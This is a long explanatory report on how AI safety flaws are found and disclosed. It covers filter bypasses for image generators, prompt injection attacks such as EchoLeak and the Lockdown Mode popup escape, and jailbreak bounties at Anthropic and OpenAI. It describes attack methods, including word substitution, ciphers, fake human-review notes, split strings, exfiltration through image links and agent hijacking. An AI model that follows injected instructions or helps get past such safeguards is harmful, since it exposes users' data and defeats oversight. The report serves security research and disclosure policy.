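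The replacement words may be nonsense to a human reader. They work because the filter and the image model respond to the same text differently, so some prompts pass the filter but still steer the model towards the forbidden subject. The attacker only needs to know whether each request got through, which the service has to reveal to every user.

The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 explicit requests. They tested the program on DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's API, and on Stable Diffusion with six different filters, one of which blocked cats and dogs so they could show harmless examples.

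| Filter | What it checks | Searches that succeeded | Average queries | Same prompt worked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 78.8% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Image, against stored phrases | 100% | 9.5 | 69.4% |
| Image classifier | Image | 100% | 17.2 | 71.5% |
| Classifier using CLIP | Image | 100% | 22.3 | 69.7% |
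| Cat and dog classifier | Image | 99.4% | 17.3 | 59.3% |
| DALL·E 2's filter | Unknown | 57.2% | 24.5 | 100% |

The success rates, including the 57.2% for DALL·E 2, are shares of whole searches rather than individual queries. Earlier methods did far worse against DALL·E 2. Three programs for fooling text classifiers succeeded at most 1% of the time, and the diluted prompts that Rando's team had written for Stable Diffusion never worked.

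The last column also gives a clue about DALL·E 2's hidden filter. Prompts that had passed a prompt filter always passed it again when reused, while image filters blocked about a third of reused prompts because the picture was different each time. DALL·E 2 behaved like the prompt filters. It may still have had an image filter, but if so, that filter wasn't stopping these pictures.

Yang and colleagues also found that filters with more parameters were harder to bypass. The text classifier was by far the largest and the only one on Stable Diffusion to stop a substantial share of the searches. But they tested only a few filters, of very different kinds, so size may not be the reason.

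- Found: by the Johns Hopkins and Duke team, by May 2023, in DALL·E 2 and in filters for Stable Diffusion.
- Reported: to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, and to Stability AI in a Zoom call, on unknown dates.
- Window: unknown.
- Response: OpenAI did not reply. Stability AI expressed interest in developing stronger filters with the team.
- Published: May 2023. The team also released its code.
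- What followed: in November 2023, DailyAI's *SneakyPrompts can jailbreak Stable Diffusion and DALL-E* reported that the prompts in the paper no longer worked, although neither company had announced a fix.

Anyone with the code could still search for new prompts, as with the suffixes of 2023. Villa and colleagues suggest that vendors detect these searches by watching for long runs of similar requests that alternate between refusal and success, though a well-funded attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

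### Shane Jones's report on DALL·E 3

In early December 2023 Shane Jones, an AI engineer at Microsoft, concluded he had found a way round the safeguards of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Designer. He reported it inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December, got no response and posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn on 14 December. Fortune (2024) reported that Jones later wrote to Microsoft's board that the company's legal team had "demanded that I delete the post", and that he deleted it.

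At the end of January 2024 he wrote to Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, and to members of both houses of Congress, accusing Microsoft of playing down the flaw.

Both companies rejected his main claim. According to TechRound, Microsoft said the techniques had not bypassed its safety filters and that it was addressing Jones's remaining concerns with him. OpenAI also denied that his technique bypassed its safeguards. It told GeekWire that protections in ChatGPT and the DALL·E API include refusing requests that name a public figure and filtering every picture before the user sees it.

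It is unknown whether anyone independent tested the technique. The two sides may also have meant different things by "bypass". A prompt that makes the model draw a forbidden picture defeats the model's training, but if an image filter then withholds the picture, the product has still blocked it. OpenAI's list of safeguards covers its own products, so it doesn't show how well Designer was protected, because Designer had Microsoft's filters around the same model.

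### The Taylor Swift images and Designer

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media found that the pictures came from a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women, and that the group used at least one free Microsoft tool, according to a passage quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* identified the tool as Designer and also traced the pictures to 4chan, an anonymous message board.

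This is good evidence that people in those groups used Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. It is weaker evidence that Designer made the Swift pictures, since the group had other tools. Some coverage missed this distinction, including VentureBeat's, which said 404 Media had traced the pictures to Designer. Microsoft disputed the claim, saying it had found no evidence for it, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. It is also unconfirmed whether anyone used the flaw Jones had reported to make the pictures.

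Microsoft had strengthened Designer's filtering of text prompts by 29 January, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that the names of several celebrities now produced only generic women with similar looks. That sounds more like prompt rewriting than refusal, but Microsoft did not confirm the method. In a statement to VentureBeat, reprinted by TipRanks, it said it had strengthened its existing safety systems and was still investigating the images.

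Microsoft had reason to close the loophole if anyone was using it for such images, so the change is not an admission about the Swift pictures. But Microsoft acted within days of a press report, whereas Jones's report to OpenAI seven weeks earlier had produced no visible result.

In March 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. He had by then collected more than 200 "concerning images" from the tool, now called Copilot Designer. According to the Boston television station WHDH, he said that a request for a picture of a car accident sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

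This complaint differed from the one he had made in December. An ordinary user could get these pictures without trying, so the companies' denial that his technique bypassed the filters did not address it. Jones told the Associated Press that the "core issue" lay in DALL·E but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If so, Microsoft could have fixed many of them without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

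Neowin reported that Microsoft blocked more text prompts a few days later. The new blocks would stop some deliberate misuse, but they would not help someone who asked for an image of a car accident unless Microsoft also blocked that harmless request. It is unknown what the FTC did with his letter.

### Timing DALL·E's filters

Villa and colleagues used DALL·E 2's response times to map its filters. They took 25 words or names that it always refused and misspelled each one slightly. The service rejected the correct spellings within a quarter of a second and the misspellings after longer, less regular delays. It probably checked prompts against a blocklist first, then ran a slower filter that could recognise the misspelled words.

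Most of DALL·E 3's refusals came within five seconds, but a small cluster came after about 12.5 seconds, slightly longer than it usually took to finish a picture. These later refusals probably came from an image filter. The service also sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted it when it was resubmitted. The researchers attribute this to the language model that rewrites each prompt, because its output varies.

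A flaw in ChatGPT's website gave a clearer view of its filters. While generating an image, ChatGPT sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it. The data also showed how long each stage took and where a refusal occurred. In 362 harmless requests, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated rewriting from drawing with five mistakes. Refusals labelled as content policy violations came before the cutoff, and another error message came only after it.

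The rewriting acted as a safeguard, because DALL·E 3 usually toned down the harmful English prompts it accepted. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the rewritten prompts harm scores that were typically 84% lower than those of the originals. The protection was weaker in some languages with little text online. Prompts in Yiddish, for example, produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as the same prompts in English. A vendor that relies on a language model to clean up prompts therefore inherits the weakness in such languages that Yong's team found in GPT-4.

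A second weakness came from combining two models. The rewriting model understood negation, but the image model largely ignored it, so the researchers could bypass the rule against pictures of public figures with negative phrasing.

Villa and colleagues reported the website flaw to OpenAI, whose security team acknowledged it. It is not known when they reported it, how much notice they gave before publishing, whether OpenAI fixed it, or whether they reported their jailbreaks separately. The paper appeared in August 2025 and proposed defences, including delaying each refusal by a time drawn at random from those of successful requests, so that refusals and pictures take equally long. Shorter random delays would not be enough, because an attacker could repeat a request until the timing difference became clear. The drawback of the longer delay is that people whose harmless requests are refused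 would wait as long as they would for a picture.

Research on newer services has moved to a gap between the two kinds of filter. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) and *TYPO* (2026) both describe attacks that make a generator write harmful text inside a picture. An image filter trained to recognise nudity or gore may not block this text. *TYPO* attacks commercial models whose weights are secret. It is unknown whether either team notified the vendors.

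## Prompt injection in products built on models

Like DALL·E 2, language models can't reliably separate a developer's words from a user's. This weakness does more harm in a product that can read a customer's email or open their files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that one email could make its Copilot assistant leak a customer's documents. In November 2026, another security company, Check Point, published a way around Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI had introduced to limit the damage from such attacks.

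### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

An assistant that answers questions about a company's documents usually uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt with the question and the developer's instructions. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens.

Developers can mark where each part of the prompt begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model more likely to respect them. Any token in the prompt, whoever supplied it, can affect which token the model writes next.

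A programmer can keep a visitor's text separate from a database command, but a language model receives instructions and data in the same input. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that filters are also weaker for prose, which has no fixed format to check against. A form can reject a date of birth that contains letters, but almost any sentence could belong in an email.

Many documents also contain legitimate instructions. If a user tells an assistant to carry out the requests in a manager's latest email, the assistant has to follow that email and ignore requests in all the others. A model that never followed instructions in documents would be safer but couldn't do this task.

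### Who is harmed

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the product. Perez and Ribeiro described two forms in 2022, according to Reddy and Gujral. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the product do a different task, and in prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to reveal its hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the product will read it, such as a web page, and another person's assistant follows it.

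| Attack | Who supplies the text | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Anyone the user harms with the answer |
| Direct injection | The user | Mainly the company that built the product |
| Indirect injection | A third party | The user, or the user's employer |

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Reddy and Gujral, for example, list a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT as a prompt injection, alongside an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to phish its users. The jailbreak gave users what they asked for, while the hidden instructions turned the product against its users. A vendor has a stronger reason to treat a flaw as a security bug when its customers are the victims.

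### The first disclosures

In May 2022 the AI security company Preamble privately reported to OpenAI that a user's text could override the instructions a developer had given to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. It is unknown what OpenAI changed in response. In September, Riley Goodside posted examples of the flaw on Twitter. He is not known to have warned OpenAI first. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison named the flaw, by then public, "prompt injection", after SQL injection attacks on databases.

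Preamble kept the flaw quiet for about four months. OpenAI could have warned developers during that time, but it could not have shipped a complete fix because nobody had one.

Goodside's examples were direct injections. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection, using hidden text in a web page to make a chatbot override its rules. It is unknown how much notice the vendors had. That summer Dropbox published its repeated-character trick as another kind of injection.

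### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an indirect injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and messages. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The attacker needed no account and no help from the victim beyond ordinary use of Copilot. The chain had five steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary request to the reader. Microsoft's injection classifier missed it.
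2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and the software retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links, but it didn't recognise the format of this one.
4. The address was that of an image, so the employee's app tried to load it without waiting for a click.
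5. The app could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and it passed the address, with the stolen details in it, to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so at most the employee would have noticed a broken image.

Only the third step depended on the model treating data as instructions. The others depended on how the surrounding software screened, retrieved and loaded content, and Microsoft could break the chain at any of them.

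*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The victim had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak, a later attack on the same product, was new because it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, which is too broad given the earlier attack.

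Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft's Security Response Center in January 2025. Microsoft had begun work on it by April and fixed it on its own servers in May, between 90 and 150 days after the report, depending on the exact dates. This is slow for a hosted service. OpenAI blocked Dropbox's repeated phrases in five days, but Microsoft had several safeguards to repair. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its research on 11 June 2025.

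Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores use the same standard scale, and both records describe a flaw that exposes information to a remote attacker who needs no privileges or user action.

Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw against them. Outsiders can't verify the second claim. The attack's last step ran through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company may have had useful records to search, but it is unknown how thoroughly it looked.

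### Why EchoLeak has a CVE number

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of software flaws. Each number contains a year and a serial number, and vendors, finders and customers use it to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Approved organisations assign the numbers, and some of them, including Microsoft, are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Severity is scored separately.

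EchoLeak was easy to describe in these terms because it let an outsider read data without authorization in one named product, and Microsoft could say when it had fixed the flaw. Most jailbreaks are harder to fit into the catalogue because the user gets a forbidden answer without gaining access to anyone's data, the same prompt may work on several companies' models, and a reworded version may work after the fix. Vendors also tend not to count jailbreaks as security flaws. OpenAI excluded them from its bug bounty programme when it opened in April 2023, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

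The type of flaw doesn't fully explain which flaws get a CVE number, though. The Lockdown Mode bypass exposed private conversations through an ordinary programming mistake, which should make it at least as suitable for the catalogue as EchoLeak. Yet Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, found no CVE number for it. Both flaws were fixed by the vendors, so customers had no patch to install in either case. Whether a flaw in a hosted AI product gets a CVE number seems to depend partly on the vendor's habits, so counting CVE numbers is a poor way to compare the safety of such products.

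### What Lockdown Mode promised

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI launched it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode turns off features that an attacker could use to send data out, including Agent Mode, Deep Research (which compiles reports from many sources) and live connections to other services. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of pages, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network".

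OpenAI calls these restrictions "deterministic". An attacker can't turn a disabled feature back on by rewording the prompt, so the protection doesn't depend on a classifier, which sometimes misjudges whether a request is dangerous.

OpenAI's promise for Lockdown Mode covered only the last stage of an attack. OpenAI explains on its help page that injected text can still appear in a saved page or an uploaded file and affect ChatGPT's answers. The mode also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, or restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that users can suspend the mode for a single conversation.

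### The popup that got out

ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page it has written. The preview runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the page's code away from the rest of the application and requires the user's approval before the page contacts outside sites. ChatGPT gained this feature in February 2026, the same month OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode.

Alexey Bukhteyev, a researcher at Check Point, found that the sandbox's permissions still let pages open popup windows that could run outside the sandbox. OpenAI had tried to control this by replacing the browser's popup function with one that asked the user first. But a page could create a second page inside itself, with its own copy of the original function. A window opened with that copy escaped both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode.

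The attacker could start from a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. The worst case was in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, where the window could open without a click, so talking to the attacker's GPT was enough to send the conversation to the attacker's server. The window could also imitate a ChatGPT update or a login page, but the victim still had to click to install malware from the desktop app.

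Check Point reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing, but neither the date nor the channel is known. OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the two permissions, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covered the disclosure on 5 November.

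Removing the permissions was more thorough than a filter that recognised Bukhteyev's page would have been, because any page of this kind needed them. It did not make the whole preview safe. A week before Check Point's disclosure, another firm, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same feature that could make victims lose control of their accounts if they opened a shared conversation and clicked the preview once.

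| | EchoLeak | Lockdown Mode bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Found | By Aim Security, by January 2025, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | By Check Point, date unknown, in ChatGPT |
| Reported | To Microsoft's Security Response Center, January 2025 | To OpenAI, date and channel unknown |
| Window | 131 to 161 days | At least 48 days |
| Response | Fixed on Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | Popup permissions removed by 18 September 2026 |
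| Published | 11 June 2025, with the attack chain | 5 November 2026, with the technique |
| What followed | CVE number; no known exploitation | No CVE number found; no known exploitation |

### Closing exits

Critics argue that such fixes block one way for data to leak but leave the model open to injection, and ChatGPT's record mostly supports this view.

In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an untrusted document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which it would carry into later conversations. OpenAI did not treat his first report as a security issue. He then planted an instruction that made ChatGPT keep sending the user's messages to his server, and OpenAI blocked this. Al-Sibai reports in *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds* that Rehberger wrote afterwards that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories.

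In 2025 the security company Radware sent a Gmail user an email with hidden instructions, which led OpenAI's Deep Research to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. Radware reported the flaw, known as ShadowLeak, in June, and OpenAI had patched it by 3 September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*.

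That November another company, Tenable, published seven ChatGPT flaws and attack techniques, some of which OpenAI had yet to fix. One disguised a dangerous link behind an address that ChatGPT trusted, much as EchoLeak had used Teams. Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking* reports that Tenable tested GPT-4o and found that several of the techniques still worked on GPT-5.

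Check Point found two more routes in 2026 before it published the popup. One used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to carry data out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI patched it on 20 February, a week after launching Lockdown Mode, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

The other, published in September, relied on an internal OpenAI service that different users' code environments could reach. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* describes how an attacker could leave a hidden task there for someone else's ChatGPT session and collect the results, including details from the victim's Gmail account. OpenAI retired the service. OpenAI is not known to have made the model better at ignoring injected instructions in any of these cases.

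The criticism applies less well to EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft changed how Copilot handles links and reportedly also gave customers ways to stop it using outside messages in some contexts, which helps because an email that never enters the prompt can't inject anything. The claim that the model "stays open" also obscures the large differences Gray Swan measured between models. Training evidently helps, but even the 2.3% success rate of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon is a poor guarantee of safety if an attacker can email thousands of people.

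Blocking the ways data can leave a product is also more useful than critics imply. Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it targets one part of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so a vendor that reliably removes one prevents the theft even if the injection succeeds. But each new feature can restore the missing part unnoticed, as the preview did.

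An injected instruction can cause harm without sending data out. It can distort a summary or plant a false memory. If the assistant can delete files or approve payments, the instruction can also cause damage inside the victim's own account. To prevent this, a vendor can require the user to confirm such actions, or keep strangers' text away from any assistant that can perform them. The second option is safer, but it would prevent an email assistant from reading mail from new customers.

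## Flaws found by invited testers and bounty hunters

Aim Security and Check Point attacked Microsoft and OpenAI products without being asked. In solicited disclosure, by contrast, the vendor invites attacks, decides what counts as a flaw, and pays or contracts the finders. The most common form is the bug bounty, a standing offer of money for each flaw that meets the vendor's conditions. Vendors also give government testers and specialist firms special access.

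Invited finders usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), so the vendor hears of a flaw at once and decides what, if anything, the public learns about it. An uninvited finder can instead set a publication date that the vendor has to work to.

### Anthropic's private bounty

Before adding Constitutional Classifiers to its products, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the team built and tested it. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the examples. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can cut it off partway. It can't judge an encoded answer, so the team trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to elicit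 one.

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had two months and could earn up to $15,000 per report. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers guarding the model blocked them at least three times. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

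None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Under a stricter rule that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

Anthropic advertised "over 3,000 hours" of testing, which is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on the testers' own accounts of their time, which may make it too high.

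One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but a product with the same bug would have leaked the same text.

Most of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got an answer so long that it included some of the expected details. None of the successful reports used well-known methods such as many-shot jailbreaking. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

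### What the newer version blocked

Anthropic then built a cheaper and less cautious version of the classifiers, which cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

These figures apply to classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same method with the prototype's broader constitution, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, so students and chemists were probably the most affected.

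Success rates on prompts written by people were much lower. On a sample from the bounty, Claude with only its safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer 14% of the time. Adding both of the prototype's classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave such an answer only 16% of the time, probably because the testers had disguised the questions so heavily that the answers got worse.

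### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, probably the newer ones, which also covered chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), updated with the results, describes eight levels, each requiring participants to get the model to answer a forbidden question. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 passed at least one level, and those 339 together spent an estimated 3,700 hours.

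Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself and adapt the prompt for some other questions. The other two passed without a universal jailbreak.

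On the third day, Anthropic had added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It gave the other two entrants a combined $25,000, bringing the total to $55,000. The successful methods included ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, role-play, replacing telltale words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. The ciphers worked even though the team had trained the input classifier to catch coded exchanges.

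Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who kept triggering them, though it normally would. Both points are sound, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

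Anthropic published the results on 13 February, a few days after the successful attacks. They described the types of attack but included no working prompts. Anthropic could publish quickly because the classifiers protected only a demonstration, so no customers were waiting for a fix.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar bounties since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry from a new chat, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. Applicants had to describe their experience and plan, and those accepted signed an NDA.

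| Model | Testing | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | From 29 July 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | Ten questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, ongoing | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

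OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made the task harder by requiring that the jailbreak not trigger moderation, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept that condition. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives the GPT-5.5 round's dates. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

The NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". No published results are known from any round, so it is unclear how many people took part, whether anyone won, or what OpenAI changed in response.

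According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI's security bounty can now pay more than three times as much for an exceptional critical flaw in its ordinary software as the company offers for a universal biology jailbreak.

### What two government institutes found

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws found by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

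The most serious flaws were in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and websites on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two software vulnerabilities that CAISI at first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

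- Found: by CAISI, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent and went on testing it after its release in July 2025. It used the product itself to help find the flaws.
- Reported: to OpenAI immediately, on an unknown date.
- Window: unknown, probably less than two months.
- Response: OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It did not describe the change.
- Published: 12 September 2025, by OpenAI, without the attack itself.
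- What followed: no further findings from this exercise are known.

Like EchoLeak, this attack could be stopped by repairing ordinary software, and OpenAI made the repair much faster than Microsoft had. It is unknown whether OpenAI also made the model harder to hijack.

AISI worked on the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and exempted their accounts from bans. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed product settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. AISI judged that the safeguards had improved substantially. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that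 an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of flaw in its classifiers. A false note claiming that a person had reviewed the text could bypass them entirely, and Anthropic patched this. Testers also evaded detection by using ciphers and by splitting harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection in response. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards to remove the underlying vulnerability instead of blocking the exploit. The testers also built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences. The article does not give dates, the number of reports or the time taken to fix each flaw.

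The companies wrote nearly all the public record of this work. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

AISI published more of its own findings in 2026. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack on safety classifiers, which the institute had already reported to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies developed mitigations. But vendors decide whom to invite as testers. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI would receive Claude Mythos 5.1 only after its release, too late to influence the safeguards at launch.

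### Does confidential testing find flaws or hide them?

A vendor will share unreleased safeguards and unguarded models only with testers who agree to keep them secret, and it can protect those testers from account bans. AISI's reports to OpenAI are good evidence that this access helps testers find flaws, although nobody has compared the same testers with and without it. Anthropic regards bounties and expert testing as complementary, with bounties bringing in many varied reports and expert teams finding subtler flaws.

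Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that someone with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on a black market. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have called the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties a potentially useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Both also warned that vendors without sound processes might mishandle the reports, according to Professional Security.

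Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, forbids participants to disclose flaws without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect companies' reputations more than the public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether the terms let a participant who finds a jailbreak tell a second vendor whose model has the same flaw. If the terms forbid it, a participant who signs with one company leaves other companies' users exposed. The companies can exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unknown how much they do.

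Their other complaint is that vendors judge reports about their own models. Anthropic scores each report by its "sole criteria and discretion", using a rubric it does not publish, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to score jailbreaks low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank FAR.AI, CAISI and AISI in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for attacking versions of the next generation of Anthropic's classifiers.

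Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that finders keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret, but be allowed to describe a flaw in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected vendors about the flaw, as Anthropic already allows in the unpaid cyber programme it opened after the 2026 suspension of Fable 5. The proposal also calls for vendors to publish their rubrics and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals.

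These changes would do little harm to vendors' security. In February 2025, Anthropic published the number of entrants and the winners' names, and reported that its classifiers had failed, without giving anyone a working attack. Vendors need time to fix a live product before disclosing a flaw, but OpenAI's fix for ChatGPT Agent took a day. The need for a fix justifies a few weeks or months of silence, but not a permanent ban on mentioning a repaired flaw.

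### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

A null result in red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it, is a statement about particular testers, a particular system and a limited time. Anthropic's private bounty shows how little it can exclude. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every T hours. The chance of finding none in H hours is then

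e^(−H/T)

With H = 4,720, this chance falls below 5% only if T is less than about 1,600 hours. So the null result is strong evidence only that such testers would need more than about 1,600 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the system in that challenge, the private bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. The calculation treats all hours as equal, but one skilled attacker may achieve more than a hundred beginners.

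The result also depends on what counts as universal. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic looked only for a jailbreak that worked on every question, because one that answered some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a novice making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. In their illustrative model, based on the most successful tester, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all of ten independent steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

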